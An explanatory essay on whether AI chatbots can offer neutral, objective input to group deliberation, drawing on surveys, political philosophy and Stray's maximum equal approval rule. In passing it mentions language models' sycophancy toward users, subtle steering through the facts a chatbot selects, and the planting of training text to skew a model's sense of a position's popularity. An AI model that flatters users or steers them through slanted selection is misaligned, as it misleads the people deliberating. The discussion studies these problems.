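# Can AI give objective, unbiased input to human deliberation? The evidence on AI neutrality

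## What does it mean to bring an AI into a group's deliberation?

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before forming a view or making a decision together. Juries, town councils and hospital ethics committees all deliberate, as do citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents study a public question and recommend an answer. Some groups now bring in a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Groups ask the model to explain the dispute, sum up what members think or help run the meeting, partly because a machine seems impartial.

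Deliberation gives members of a group a chance to change their opinions before they vote. They learn things that only one of them knew, hear objections to their own reasons, and sometimes find that they disagree about less than they thought. To measure this change, the organisers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, time for discussion and access to experts, and then survey them again. Deliberation also makes the result more legitimate, since people who lose an argument have more reason to accept the result if they had a proper hearing.

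Deliberation easily goes wrong when a party to the dispute runs it. A shop owner who chairs a meeting about parking can call on friends first and leave no time for everyone else. So groups look for an impartial outsider: a chair to share out speaking time, a mediator to find wording that both camps can sign, or an expert witness to report the evidence. These outsiders can still sway a close decision through the order of speakers, the phrasing of a draft or the choice of which studies to mention. Groups accept this power because they believe the outsider has no stake in the decision, and because they can usually ask who pays the expert or replace the chair.

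### What people disagree about

Suppose the residents of a town must decide whether to close their main street to cars. They disagree partly about factual questions, such as whether traffic will move to the side streets, whether the shops will lose or gain customers, and how many people cars injure there each year. Perhaps nobody at the meeting knows the answers, but traffic counts, accident records and the experience of other towns can help answer them, and others can correct a resident who has the numbers wrong.

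Other disagreements are about values, meaning what counts as good or fair. Two residents could agree on every traffic count and still disagree about who a street is for. One may think it belongs first to the people who live on it, while the other thinks a public road is for everyone who needs to get through, and that a council has no business taking it away from drivers who have done nothing wrong.

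People who share values and agree on the facts can still have different priorities. Two neighbours may both care about clean air and about a disabled man who needs to park outside the pharmacy, but disagree about which concern should give way when the town cannot satisfy both, or about whether the money would do more good at the school crossing.

In a real meeting, people mix factual claims with value judgments. "Closing the street will hurt the town" contains a forecast about trade and a view about whose losses count as the town's. Evidence can test the forecast, but residents can't work out from traffic data how many minutes of detour a quieter street is worth. If a chatbot answers "Should we close the main street?" with a plain yes, the answer includes a ranking of concerns that the residents did not choose, and it may look like a finding of fact. What counts as a neutral reply therefore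 depends on which part of the question the reply addresses.

### Adviser, mediator, facilitator

As an **adviser**, the AI answers questions, often privately and before the meeting starts. For example, a resident might ask what happened to shops in towns that closed a street, and read the AI's summary. The AI influences the resident by selecting which towns to include, whether to lead with the successes or the failures, and how much doubt to express about the figures. A resident with no other source cannot tell that a town is missing. If forty residents consult the same chatbot the night before, they may arrive with much the same briefing and bring less of the varied knowledge that the meeting was meant to pool.

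A **mediator** drafts statements of what the group thinks. In a typical procedure, the members write their opinions, the model turns these into one or more candidate statements, the members rank or criticise the candidates, and the model revises. Wording matters most in this role. A model might summarise the same thirty letters as "Residents support a trial closure, provided deliveries can continue" or as "Residents are divided, though many would accept a trial". Either could be defensible, but a council would act on them differently. The members have a safeguard because they can read the statement and reject it, but they don't see the other statements the model could have written, and few of them will have read all thirty letters.

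The **facilitator** helps run a live discussion. It invites quiet members to speak, recaps the last ten minutes, proposes moving on, or asks someone to rephrase an insult. It can affect what happens to the street without offering any opinion on it. Inviting someone who drives to work to speak at the right moment changes what the group talks about next, and so does suggesting that the group move on just as an awkward objection is gathering support. This influence is hard to spot because no single intervention looks like an argument.

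*Steering* here means any effect of the AI's presence or wording on what people decide, whether or not anyone intended it. One chatbot can fill all three roles in a single evening, and a group that has checked the chatbot's advice for steering still knows little about whether its summaries steer people.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, a motorists' leaflet as readily as a cyclists' one, but it is not yet much use as an adviser.

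In post-training, human raters, or other models standing in for them, judge sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. This stage largely determines how long the model's answers are, when it declines a request, and whether it responds to a contested question with a verdict or a survey of opinions.

The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or operator supplies before the user writes anything. A council that offered residents a chatbot for the street consultation could add its own instructions, such as to keep answers short and refer planning questions to the clerk. Residents would normally see the chatbot's replies but not these instructions.

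Many chatbots can also search the web. The software fetches pages and adds passages from them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. An answer about the main street may then depend on whether the search found pages from the traders' association or the cycling campaign.

Finally, chatbots can personalise their answers using what they have stored or inferred about the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that ChatGPT's memory system draws on earlier conversations to tailor later ones, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory switched off, models often still have access to the user's full name, rough location and usage data. Two neighbours may get different answers to the same question about the street if one has been asking about bicycle repairs and the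 other about van insurance.

The model uses all this material to compute how probable each possible next fragment is, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this randomness, any one reply is only one of many the model could have given to the same material. The Princeton researchers sent each question several times through users' own accounts, partly because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. Researchers can also test the bare model through a programming interface, but that may not show what a resident would read in the finished product, which has a system prompt, a search tool and memory.

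People make choices at each of these stages. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a short primer on how language models handle politics, lists the selection of training data, post-training, system prompts and the surrounding software among the places where a developer's aims take effect. Those aims differ between developers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it seeks political even-handedness, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, emphasizes objectivity. According to press reports cited in the primer, Google's Gemini has been much more reluctant than its rivals to answer questions about politicians and elections.

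### How many people ask chatbots about politics

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Around four in ten use them to search for information, but only 13% use them to get news.

Estimates of chatbot use for election information vary widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, reported that 8% of adults were using chatbots for this purpose in mid-October, three weeks before the midterms. The Center for Information Technology Policy compares this with a figure of 40% from two American civic organisations, the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and notes that the result depends on how the question is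 asked.

Differences in the questions can explain the gap, which is too large to be sampling error given Pew's margin of plus or minus 1.5 points. Pew asked about one kind of tool and one set of elections, at one moment. The 40% is the share of adults who have used AI for election-related information, which could include other tools and earlier occasions. The number rises quickly in other surveys with broader questions. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in April, asked about informing oneself on politics in general. Roughly 56% said they never use chatbots for this, which leaves about 44% who do so at least occasionally, close to the NCoC and Carter Center figure.

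The figure also depends on whether rare users are counted. In the Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely, so the same answers can be reported as 9% or 25%. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* measured intentions instead. Its May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters, found that 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. So 8% is a fair figure for people who were consulting a chatbot about these elections shortly before they voted, and something near 40% for people who have ever turned to AI on such matters. Neither figure necessarily includes people who see AI text without looking for it, such as the AI summaries at the top of search results, which six in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues they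 read.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the October survey, describes what these users wanted to know. Among them, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The survey included only 427 of these users, so each share could be off by nearly six points. Adults under 50 were more likely to use chatbots for election information than older adults (11% versus 4%).

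*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on conversations with ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Political questions made up between 5 and 18% of the queries, and users asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for. This is consistent with Pew's survey, since a person who asks once for help in choosing and twenty times for facts counts as a "yes" in the survey but adds only one such request to Nagler's records. In a Verasight survey, 63% said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate. If a chatbot does sway such people, it will probably do so more through the facts it selects than through outright recommendations.

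### The hope and the worry

The hopeful view compares AI with the ways people inform themselves now. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University who has studied AI persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "it is important to think about what is the alternative". Most voters will not spend hours in the county clerk's office. Velez said that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead, but that the AI tools have been getting more accurate. For the residents of the main street, the alternative is perhaps a neighbour's leaflet and a half-remembered news story. A chatbot doesn't own a shop on the street or need to park there. It can also explain the traffic study at any hour, as many times as needed, to someone too embarrassed to ask at the meeting.

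The hope has some support on plain factual matters. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton tested chatbots and AI search summaries on when, where and how to vote, and found most answers accurate about 92 to 95% of the time. But accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

The worry is that an AI's answers may be slanted, meaning that they systematically favour one side by what they say, stress or leave out. Slanted human chairs are common too, but each affects only one meeting, and across a country their leanings partly cancel out. A widely used model could bring the same leaning to thousands of meetings at once. A personalised chatbot might instead lean a little towards whoever is asking, which would still be a concern. People discount a shop owner's opinion on parking because they know about the shop, but they have no such reason to discount a source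 they believe to be neutral. Not everyone can easily check what they read, either. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of American adults, found that many struggle to determine what information is true.

Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studying chatbots' election answers. The team thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias, but Adam Berinsky, one of its leaders, said that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source. Velez is sympathetic to the hopeful view, but he also expects the current tools to favour the more vocal candidates.

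Both positions can be partly right. A chatbot might inform the residents better than the leaflet does and still shift all their opinions in the same direction. How much that matters depends on the size of the shift, whether people notice it, and whether it lasts through an evening of argument with neighbours who disagree.

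## What would count as a neutral or objective answer?

Anyone who calls an answer biased must have some idea of what a neutral one would be. People who ask for a neutral chatbot mean at least six different things by it, and an answer can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot, "Should we close the main street to cars?" The council's traffic engineers have done a sound study and predict that closing it would halve the injuries there and add four minutes to the average drive across town. Nobody can say what would happen to the shops, because trade rose in some comparable towns and fell in others.

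### Six standards and one street

*Accuracy* requires every factual claim in the answer to be true and stated with no more confidence than the evidence supports. An answer can be accurate if it correctly reports the engineers' injury forecast and describes a child hit by a car last spring, but omits the four minutes and the shops. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, lists ways to mislead people using only true statements, such as omitting key facts, picking convenient examples, or questioning the credibility of some sources and not others.

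A chatbot could instead *express no opinion*. Fisher, Appel and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, distinguish refusal, where the model declines to respond, from avoidance, where it offers something related that doesn't answer the question. In their example of avoidance, someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. The equivalent here, telling the resident how long the main street is, would be safe but nearly useless. A reply can also lean heavily toward one side without recommending anything. Most readers would see that "Some drivers worry about parking, while engineers expect closure to prevent injuries" favors closure.

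*Balanced coverage* means setting out all the reasonable views. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, says neutral writing lays out every side of a dispute without implying that any is correct. He adds that giving each side equal space is not always fair. For the main street, a balanced answer would give the cases for and against closure, and probably the case for a trial closure with delivery hours. Somebody still has to decide whether a proposal to ban cars from the whole town is reasonable enough to include. Fisher and colleagues take the idea of reasonable pluralism from the philosopher John Rawls, and they point out that he deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

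American broadcasters once had to meet a legal version of this standard. From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe it led stations to avoid controversial topics instead.

*Symmetry* requires the same treatment when the sides are swapped. A tester can ask the chatbot for the best case for closing the street, then for the best case for keeping it open, and compare the two for length, care and number of caveats. The tester can also ask the same question twice, once as a cyclist and once as a van driver. Neither test requires the tester to know what the town ought to do. But a chatbot can pass the first test by refusing both requests or by arguing both sides equally badly. Symmetry can also conflict with accuracy. The engineers have good evidence about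 injuries, but nobody has good evidence about trade, so a chatbot that stated both forecasts with the same confidence would misstate how certain one of them is.

Under *equal approval*, the people in the dispute judge the answer. It passes if the same share of each camp thinks it treats their view fairly.

The strictest standard is *no effect on what people conclude*. Researchers could poll residents before and after they read the answer and count any shift as a failure. This would rule out steering, but it would also rule out learning. A resident who learns that closure would halve the injuries may have good reason to change her mind, and deliberative polls exist partly to find out what people think once they have learned such things. Stray argues that a model trained to leave opinions unchanged would have to hide its best evidence, argue against anyone who was wavering, or lie. He compares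 this to a known problem in robotics, where a robot penalized for any change in its surroundings will also try to stop people from changing them. Requiring only that equal numbers of residents move each way would not help much, since good evidence rarely moves people equally in both directions.

A short answer could give the injury forecast, the four minutes and the mixed evidence on trade, then leave the choice to the residents. It would be accurate and state no opinion. It would cover the main considerations, though a shopkeeper might object that it puts injuries first. It would probably also persuade some people to support closure. Whether it is neutral depends on which standard the critic uses.

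### Aim, justification and effect

Political philosophers faced this difficulty earlier, when they asked whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Their main distinction is between what a government intends and what its policies cause.

Rawls described *neutrality of aim* in *Political Liberalism*. In the passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, the state must do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine rather than another". A comprehensive doctrine is a religion or philosophy that covers most of life. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates this from *neutrality of justification*, which a state violates when its fundamental reason for a policy includes a judgment about the value of a particular way of life. Rawls makes a related demand of citizens in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*. On fundamental political questions,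 they should offer one another reasons addressed to citizens as citizens, rather than their religious or philosophical doctrines about the whole truth. Patten also defines *neutrality of effects*, which a state violates when a policy makes one way of life more successful than it would otherwise have been and the state does nothing to offset this for the rivals.

Patten uses the example of an established church to show that a policy can favour one side even when the reasons for it are neutral. Legislators may give the majority religion official status only because they expect citizens to respect the government more, without having any view about whether the religion is true. Similarly, a chatbot company might tell its model to dwell on drivers' concerns because drivers buy more subscriptions. The company would have made no judgment about cars, but the residents would still get a slanted answer.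 A slant can also arise unintentionally from training text that nobody chose with the main street in mind. A developer's sincere statement that it favours neither side is therefore weak evidence that its model's answers are neutral.

Judging neutrality by effects has the opposite problem, because almost nothing would count as neutral. Patten notes that even basic liberties make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their followers, and few liberals think the state should compensate for this. Likewise, almost any informative answer about the street will help one side more than the other.

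Patten proposes *neutrality of treatment* as a solution. A state treats ways of life neutrally when its policies accommodate them equally, whatever the outcome. He imagines a philanthropist who could give two worthy projects equal grants, or give each what it needs for both to be equally successful. Only the equal grants are neutral treatment. In another example, a local authority lets any group book a field for the team sport of its choice. Softball players benefit far more than cricketers, who are too few for a game, but the authority has treated both groups alike.

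Under the symmetry standard, a chatbot could give each camp its best arguments and subject both to the same scrutiny, then accept that one case may turn out stronger. Equal treatment is hard to measure, because even if two paragraphs are the same length, one may be argued much better than the other.

Patten also holds that neutrality doesn't need a neutral justification. He bases it on the liberal value that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the life they actually want, and he accepts that other values sometimes outweigh it. A council could likewise want an impartial chatbot because it thinks residents should make up their own minds, which is itself a view about how towns should be run.

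Joseph Raz set a stricter test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which Iwasa (2010) quotes at length in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. For Raz, someone is neutral only if they could affect how the parties fare, help or hinder them equally, and act as they do because the effect is equal. He calls this principled neutrality, or by-product neutrality if the equal effect is accidental.

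Even this demanding kind of neutrality can be unfair. Raz borrows a case from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. The older, stronger child wins if the father stays out of it, and still wins if he helps both equally. In the town, the traders' association may have a consultant's report while the people on the side streets have only a petition. A chatbot that polishes both submissions equally well will preserve the traders' advantage.

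Raz also argues that whether someone is neutral depends on a baseline, and that there may be no rational way to choose one. His example is Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, when it had no dealings with either country. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied a useful commodity that only one side lacked. Most people would say that it stayed neutral by sending nothing. But if withholding help counts as hindering, then sending nothing hurt that side more than the other. The effect of a chatbot's answer also depends on the comparison. The same reply might leave a resident more in favour of closure than the traders' leaflet would have, but less in favour than the whole traffic study would have. Iwasa concludes that political neutrality is almost impossible to achieve, although Fisher and colleagues note that Raz accepted neutrality can be a matter of degree.

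### Eight senses of objectivity

An objective answer responds to evidence and sound method, so unlike a neutral answer, it may favor one side. Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, finds eight senses of "objectivity" in use. She argues that calling something objective in any of these senses conveys "I endorse this and you should too", and she sorts the senses by what a person would have to examine to check the claim.

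Two of the senses concern how people interact with the physical world. A result has *manipulable* objectivity if people can reliably use it to do other things, as engineers might use a traffic model to reroute buses successfully. It has *convergent* objectivity if independent methods lead to it. For example, if roadside counters, cameras and bus delays all indicate the same volume of traffic, the result is probably not due to an error in one instrument.

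Three more kinds of objectivity concern one person's reasoning. *Detached* objectivity means never letting wishes replace evidence. *Value-free* objectivity means keeping values out of the reasoning altogether, and *value-neutral* objectivity means taking a balanced position across the range of values. Douglas defends detachment but thinks the value-free ideal is a mistake, because a careful reasoner has to decide which errors would be worse. Suppose weak evidence suggests that closure would delay ambulances. An adviser who mentions it may frighten people needlessly, but leaving it out may conceal a danger. The adviser has to decide how strong evidence must be to include it. That depends partly on which mistake matters more, and a traffic count can't settle that. Douglas thinks a value-neutral position suits a survey of a legitimate dispute, such as one between local jobs and environmental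 health, but she would not use it where one end of the range is racist or sexist.

The remaining senses describe how groups reach results. *Procedural* objectivity means that the outcome is the same no matter who carries out the procedure, as when marking a multiple-choice test. *Concordant* objectivity means that competent observers agree when asked separately. *Interactive* objectivity also requires them to argue with one another and find out why they differ.

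Douglas warns that rigid procedures remove individual judgment but keep the values built into their design, such as which inputs count and where the thresholds lie. The same applies to chatbots, which may appear to offer procedural objectivity because no individual's mood affects their answers. A chatbot is also a less uniform procedure than a marking key, because its replies vary randomly.

Douglas argues that none of the eight senses of objectivity reduces to another. For example, an adviser with no stake in the street can be fully detached and still rely on a broken traffic counter. Residents who all got the same figure from one chatbot may take their agreement as confirmation, but agreement supports a result only when people reach it by independent routes.

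### Can a lone adviser be objective?

Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), treats objectivity as a property of a community and its methods. In a sentence that Douglas quotes, a method of inquiry is objective "to the degree that it permits transformative criticism", meaning criticism that can change what the community accepts. Longino names four conditions. The community must have recognised places to publish criticism, have shared standards for judging it, respond to it, and give its members equal intellectual authority. The idea is that every inquirer has assumptions they cannot see, and that people who don't share those assumptions are most likely to notice them.

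A chatbot that advises one resident at home meets these conditions poorly. If the resident objects, the model may well revise its answer, but only in that conversation. The neighbour who asks the next morning may get the original answer, and the shopkeeper who would have spotted the missing delivery figures never sees either version. The revision may not be a response to criticism in Longino's sense, because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user more than is warranted. The model may therefore accept a bad objection as readily as a good one. Authority is also unequal if the resident has nowhere else to look.

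None of this makes the answer false. Several of Douglas's senses of objectivity apply to a single reasoner, and she observes that one person working alone can gather convergent evidence. But a lone adviser cannot supply the assurance that comes from having faced critics with different assumptions. A council could provide some of that by publishing the chatbot's briefing with its sources, inviting both camps to criticize it, and correcting it for everyone. On Longino's view, that process, and not any property of the model, would make the briefing objective. The process would still work best on the factual parts of the dispute.

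The community also has to decide who belongs to it. Douglas argues that discussion needs shared standards and some competence, but that strict entry requirements leave a group of like-minded people who may share a mistake. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, argues that if objectivity needs diverse critics, Longino's account seems to require science to cultivate racist and sexist researchers. The common reply is that such people exclude themselves by failing to respond to criticism. Hicks finds this inadequate and argues that their odious moral views are sufficient reason to marginalise them. If Hicks is right, a community needs to make some moral judgments before it can run the process that is supposed to make it objective.

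### Maximum equal approval

Stray thinks "objectivity" is too incoherent to train a model on, and he starts from Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. An article meets that standard if all the major participants in a dispute could read it and agree that it presents their views accurately, and as completely as the context permits, even if they still disagree with one another. In February 2025, Stray turned this into a measurable rule he called *maximum equal approval*.

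To apply it to the main street, researchers would first identify the camps, such as those for and against closure. They would write many candidate answers to the resident's question and show each one to a sample from both camps. They would ask readers whether the text fairly represents their view, among others, not whether it is the text they would have chosen. The researchers would then calculate the percentage of each camp that approves of each answer. Among the answers that both camps approve at the same rate, they would choose the one with the highest rate.

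Suppose three candidates produce these invented results:

| Answer | Approval, for closure | Approval, against closure | Sum | Gap | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 120 | 40 | 40% |
| B | 55% | 55% | 110 | 0 | 55% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 60 | 0 | 30% |

Someone who wanted the greatest total approval would pick A. Someone who wanted only equality could not choose between B and C, although C satisfies hardly anyone. Stray's rule selects B. Total approval also depends on the size of the camps. Across the whole town, A would have more approval than B whenever supporters of closure made up more than 37.5% of residents. Stray's rule ignores the size of the camps, so a majority cannot get a more flattering answer because of its size.

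Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) state the rule formally in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y. The researchers first discard every answer for which some other answer has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, the researchers choose the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|. In the example, B eliminates C, and B is then chosen over A because B's gap is zero and A's is 40.

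Instead of the gap, the researchers could measure imbalance by the ratio of the two scores, or choose the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side. Along the frontier, any gain in one side's approval means a loss in the other's. So if the frontier is continuous and includes answers that favour each side, it has exactly one point where approval is equal, and all three measures select it. The rule can still greatly reduce one side's approval for the sake of equality. It would select B over an answer with 75% approval in one camp and 54% in the other, although B's approval is twenty points lower in the first camp and only one point higher in the second.

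Stray and colleagues tested the rule on 7,434 Americans and 20 disputes about values, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They adapted nearly all their questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated, and collected eight answers to each. These included five models' ordinary replies, one reply written for each side, and a balanced reply with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer for each, without knowing which model had written it.

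The balanced replies scored an average of 0.68 out of 1 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal side. One-sided replies scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and below 0.5 with the other. The balanced reply was the maximum equal approval answer on 60% of the issues. It also had the highest combined score on average, so the conflict between answers A and B is possible but was not typical of these disputes.

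The main results use people's agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", which differs slightly from the question Stray first proposed. The researchers also asked about fairness, bias and inclusion, and found that the ratings were closely correlated. On average, people's fairness ratings were at most 2% lower for a balanced reply than for one that argued only for their side. People seem to be poor at noticing unfairness in their own favour, so the rule needs ratings from the other side too.

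### Who counts as a side, and what they approve of

The arithmetic is simple with two groups, but shopkeepers, bus passengers and parents may all want different things from a town's main street. The formal rule can handle more than two groups by using a different measure of imbalance. In practice, Stray thinks researchers may be able to consider as few as three to five. He would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and he calls choosing them perhaps the most challenging part of the proposal.

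Stray and colleagues suggest a method for identifying the sides of a debate from survey data. If an answer has room for *k* positions in a population of *n*, the method guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people. In a town of 8,000 with room for four positions, the threshold is 2,000. Because the method counts people without considering how much each has at stake, 200 disabled residents who need to park near the pharmacy have no such guarantee, although closure might harm them more than anyone. Stray also warns that someone could make a model treat a position as more widespread than it is, for instance by planting text in its training data.

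A bitter camp can lower the equal approval rate. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as slanted against them. Stray accepts that the best equal rate might be only 20% on some questions. In the 2026 test, conservatives' approval on abortion was 26% lower for the balanced reply than for the reply on their side, and the researchers attributed such large drops to dislike of seeing the other side included at all. A camp that understood the rule could also withhold its approval until the answer shifted in its favor.

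Equal approval may also be unjust when one side has much more power, as with Montefiore's two children. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, and the rule gives minorities more weight than their numbers would. They add that favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that people often dispute which side has more power. They do not rule out unequal weights in some situations.

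People may also approve of falsehoods. Stray answers that each camp checks the other. If a reply supports closure with a made-up injury figure, opponents will call it unfair and its score will drop. This should work for errors that hurt one side and that someone on that side can recognise. It doesn't protect against mistakes that both camps share, such as an old belief about how many cars use the street.

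Stray would have a chatbot include the best flat-earth arguments when answering a user who believes them, in the hope that the user finds the case for a round earth more convincing. He would not have it hedge about the earth's shape with everyone. Stray and colleagues also suspect that most factual disputes are about which sources to trust. They expect the rule to push models towards the truth, but say that this still needs testing, and their 20 issues were all questions of policy and values. Stray's earlier research plan, *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), listed telling the truth as a separate goal from winning trust on both sides.

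## Can any answer be fully neutral, and should it be when the evidence favours one side?

Fisher and colleagues argue that AI cannot be politically neutral, meaning that it cannot avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give several reasons, some from political philosophy and some from the way developers build language models. Most of these reasons are sound, but some rule out only perfect neutrality, and others rule out only one kind of neutrality.

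### Why neutrality might be impossible

One argument is that neutrality is a political position, because people who want an even-handed chatbot already value tolerance and civility, and not everyone does. The legal scholar Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, likewise argued that a neutral state is one idea of politics among several, including theocracy and Stalinism, and that there is no neutral way to argue for it.

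Perry is right about the reasons for wanting neutrality. But a referee who believes in fair play can still apply the offside rule equally to two teams, even if one team doesn't share that belief. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. Perry's argument is stronger when the dispute is about basic rights. Fisher and colleagues drew some of their chatbot test questions from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a good answer to these needed no balancing. Someone who rejects one of those rights would correctly call that taking sides.

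A chatbot that always gave the answer halfway between left and right would favour moderates, who have political views too. In Iwasa's numerical example of this difficulty, two citizens want different amounts of a public good, −4 and 6. The state can treat them equally by supplying 1, which is five units from each. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, that amount favours her, and no other amount is equally far from all three. The state could supply 1,000, which is proportionally almost equally far from everyone, but nobody wants that much. Evasive chatbot answers are neutral in much the same way, because they are about equally far from what each person wants.

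Because of this, a chatbot can't be neutral by choosing a point on a scale. It can instead describe what all three citizens want and why. But a real town has more than three opinions about its main street, and a readable answer has to leave some out.

Refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem either, because inaction tends to favour whoever is already stronger. The philosopher Wojciech Sadurski disputed this argument as applied to Raz's example of Uruguay, which stayed out of a distant war. He argued that countries go to war with reasonable expectations about who will supply them, so Uruguay hindered nobody by withholding supplies that nobody expected. Iwasa replies that reasonable people can expect different things. If a chatbot won't help with letters about the street, a resident who has used it for every official letter this year loses more than the traders' association, which can pay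 a consultant. A chatbot that refuses everyone treats them alike but affects them unequally. Refusal is therefore a poor default, though this argument doesn't apply to a chatbot that answers.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. But a system could be neutral even if nobody could confirm it, just as a coin may be fair even if no number of tosses can prove it. Enough tosses of a fair coin will still show that any bias is small. Researchers can likewise show a chatbot's answer to randomly chosen residents and estimate how far it shifts their views, with a margin of error. If they use Stray's rule of maximum equal approval, they can ignore the makers' intentions.

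The technical argument is that a model's training text carries its writers' views, and the raters in post-training have views of their own. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that left-leaning documents are 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in the open training datasets it examined. Slanted material doesn't guarantee slanted answers, because a developer who can measure the slant can try to correct it, but the developer first has to choose a standard of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues describe the complete removal of bias as an unsolved research challenge, which is a weaker claim than impossibility. They add that replies vary at random, so a model could be neutral on average and still give one resident a slanted reply. A council can avoid this by checking one reply and giving everybody the same text.

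*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the term "bias", which normally means a deviation from the true value. It argues that if nobody can define political neutrality, there is no true value to deviate from, and it favours measuring ideology instead, meaning the pattern of positions a model expresses. There may be more agreement about neutrality than this suggests. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models to judge the neutrality of articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's rival encyclopedia, using a definition inspired by Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers deleted the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, the verdicts almost always pointed the same way. But the judges were models, which may have learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training.

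### Neutrality by degrees

Raz accepted that neutrality comes in degrees, so Fisher and colleagues give up on full neutrality and propose eight techniques for approximating it. But Iwasa reads Raz's book as arguing that a state can't even approximate neutrality.

Both readings can be right if degrees of neutrality only make sense relative to a baseline. If people agree to judge answers by how equally the two camps approve of them, an answer with a 5-point approval gap is more neutral than one with a 40-point gap. It may not be more neutral on other baselines, because the second answer might do better on accuracy or coverage. On nearly any baseline, though, a reply that mocks drivers and leaves out their case is less neutral than one that does neither. Users notice such differences too. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both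 Republicans and Democrats saw a left lean in popular models, and that many models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

The philosophers were also asking for more neutrality than a chatbot needs. Raz distinguished *comprehensive* neutrality from *narrow* neutrality. Comprehensive neutrality means helping or hindering the parties equally in everything relevant to their conflict, while narrow neutrality covers only the things they want because of the conflict. Selling one army weapons violates both kinds, but continuing to sell it food violates only comprehensive neutrality. Raz thought a state would need comprehensive neutrality, because citizens' conflicts over how to live involve the whole of life. Sadurski answered that many conflicts involve only part of it, such as a dispute over obscene books. Iwasa doubts that a state can manage even narrow neutrality.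 However, replying to a question about one street is a much smaller task than governing a country, and a reply can set out both sides' reasons without deciding the dispute in either side's favour.

There is still a case against certifying any chatbot as neutral without stating the standard used and how closely the chatbot meets it, but that does not excuse developers who stop trying to make chatbots more neutral.

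### False balance

Even where a chatbot could be neutral, neutrality may be the wrong aim. Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a model that gives each side equal room may have to include misinformation. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) describes President Trump's executive order on "woke AI", which requires the language models used by the federal government to be both truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. If neutrality means giving the sides equal credence, a developer can't always meet both requirements when the evidence favours one side.

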